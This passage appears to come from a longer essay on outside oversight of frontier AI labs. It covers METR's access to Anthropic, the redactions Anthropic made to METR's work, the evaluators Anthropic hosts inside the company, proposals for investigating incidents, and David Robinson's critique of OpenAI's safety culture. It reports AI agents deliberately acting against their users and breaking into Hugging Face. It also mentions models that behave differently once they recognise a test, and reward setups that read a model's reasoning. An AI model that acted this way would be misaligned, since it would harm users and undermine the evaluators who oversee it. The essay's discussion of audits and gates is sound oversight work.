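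Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR as saying that its understanding of what might slow Anthropic's progress changed several times as it received more detailed information. A reviewer who stopped after the first set of documents could therefore have reached a different conclusion.

Readers can check much less of this than METR could. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether METR's findings depended on it. It acknowledged that readers have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

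Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. That concern is reasonable for evidence about research methods, but it would be a weaker reason to hide whether a reward function had read a model's reasoning, because a count of faulty episodes wouldn't help a competitor much.

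The terms of METR's work with Anthropic have varied. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based on far less information than the November assessment. Anthropic has since given a METR team much wider access.

| METR's work | What it could see | What Anthropic could remove |
|---|---|---|
| Review of misalignment risks, October 2026 | Only Anthropic's internal risk report | Any part, or the whole review; it removed nothing |
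| Assessment of research speed, November 2026 | The private risk report, internal data and interviews | Any information that was not already public |
| Team inside the company, announced October 2026 | Systems broadly comparable to those Anthropic's own risk staff use | Limited categories, such as customer data and some details of model design |

An outside review is also more useful if the reviewer follows up. METR (2026) published an original and an updated review of Anthropic's February risk report, because it expected the company to revise the public text. METR promised a further update if changes in the published version affected its opinions.

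### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the plan for the third arrangement in the table. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the consulting firm Accenture. It has had early discussions with other organisations, including Hugging Face. Anthropic wants evaluators who have expertise in testing advanced models and hold no shares in the company they evaluate.

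Anthropic has given six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal tools, and they can publish without its approval, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They are so far the only team in the highest of three tiers for evaluators. Those in the lowest tier, including SecureBio, do narrower reviews and need permission to publish. OpenAI has promised to introduce a similar approach, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

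Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place permanent inspectors in the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs thinks the comparison weakens Anthropic's case, because large banks get whole teams of examiners with decades of practice behind them. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with documents and to find real problems only in the areas they have time to examine.

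Krell is probably right if the team tries to read everything. Six people could cover more by choosing a few rules and testing them automatically. For instance, they might run the invariance test on every environment, using replacement text that Anthropic's engineers had not seen. They could also compare the list of environments with the training logs to find any that were missing.

Giving outside evaluators access is easier than making them independent. Bank examiners work for a regulator with legal powers, whereas Anthropic chose METR and could presumably end the arrangement. Evaluators who share an office with the staff they assess may also become reluctant to embarrass them. Illinois's law will require independent audits from 2028, but until then developers there have no legal duty to keep an evaluator.

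METR wants outsiders to investigate serious incidents as well. Its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 documented 44 cases in which AI agents at major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR thinks investigators should be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. For deeper investigations, METR suggests removing parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes.

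An investigation could reveal whether a faulty training environment caused an incident, which nobody can learn from a policy or a finished model alone. But a full investigation might take weeks or months, so METR suggests starting with narrower ones to give the public the basic facts sooner.

### David Robinson's case for culture

David Robinson led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI published with its major launches, overseeing reports on 12 launches in his three and a half years there. He also led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework. He resigned in 2026 and published an essay in *The Atlantic* arguing that the company was not being careful enough. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, he called for looking "deeper than specific rules or new laws" and talking about culture.

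Robinson criticises OpenAI for relying on "iterative deployment", releasing systems and strengthening safeguards as problems emerge. The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* quotes his view that the company does not take enough care as it "sprints from one launch to the next". He wants developers to hire safety experts from other fields. As far as he knew, none of his colleagues had worked on making aircraft fly safely or keeping nuclear reactors from melting down.

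OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. It is also expanding its work with outside evaluators and its real-time monitoring, according to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*. Joshua Achiam, who works at OpenAI, called the core of Robinson's critique "substantial and correct". Miles Brundage, another critic of the industry's approach, agreed with Robinson and regretted helping to spread the idea of iterative deployment. He still thinks developers should learn from experience, but objects to releasing products with known flaws.

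Robinson wrote many of the documents that outsiders use to judge OpenAI's safety, so his doubts about the work behind them deserve weight. He is only one person, though, and may not have met every colleague with relevant experience. OpenAI's handling of early warnings supports his doubts. On 27 June, two weeks before its agents broke into Hugging Face, on-call staff advised letting an earlier hacking test continue. People used to working in a nuclear plant might have stopped it without a written instruction. Mowshowitz goes further and argues that rules are hopeless without a strong safety culture, because people determined to game them will always find a way.

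Anthropic provides the strongest evidence against relying on culture. Mowshowitz thinks the company works hard on its safety culture and that this shows, especially among technical staff, though he finds the culture inadequate even there. Yet its reward functions still read models' reasoning. Conscientious engineers can't avoid a fault they don't know about, but an automated test can catch it even if the engineers are careless. Developers can also install a test within weeks, and an auditor can check whether it works, whereas a company that announces a better culture gives outsiders much less to examine.

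Experience in other fields doesn't guarantee that a safety step will work either. The organisations responsible for the Nimrod safety case had worked with military aircraft for decades. Some methods may also transfer poorly to AI, because a model, unlike an aircraft part, may behave differently when it recognises a test. Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* notes that Robinson himself worries about models that do well in alignment tests and then act differently in use. He has asked for new science on this problem before developers build much more capable models. Until researchers can measure how a model will behave outside tests, developers can't build a reliable gate for that behaviour.

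Robinson's examples also include hard safeguards. He wants "layers of redundancy" so that inevitable human errors do not lead to disaster, and a gate can be one of those layers. Experts from other fields could help decide which gates a developer needs, and might insist on testing them.

Culture still matters after the gates are in place. Suppose an environment fails the invariance test the night before an expensive training run. Staff can repair the environment, but they can also exempt it, weaken the test or call the result a false alarm. The developer could require someone outside the team to approve every exemption, and give the list of exemptions to evaluators inside the company. This would delay some runs unnecessarily, and executives could still overrule the approver, but the evaluators would know and could tell the public.
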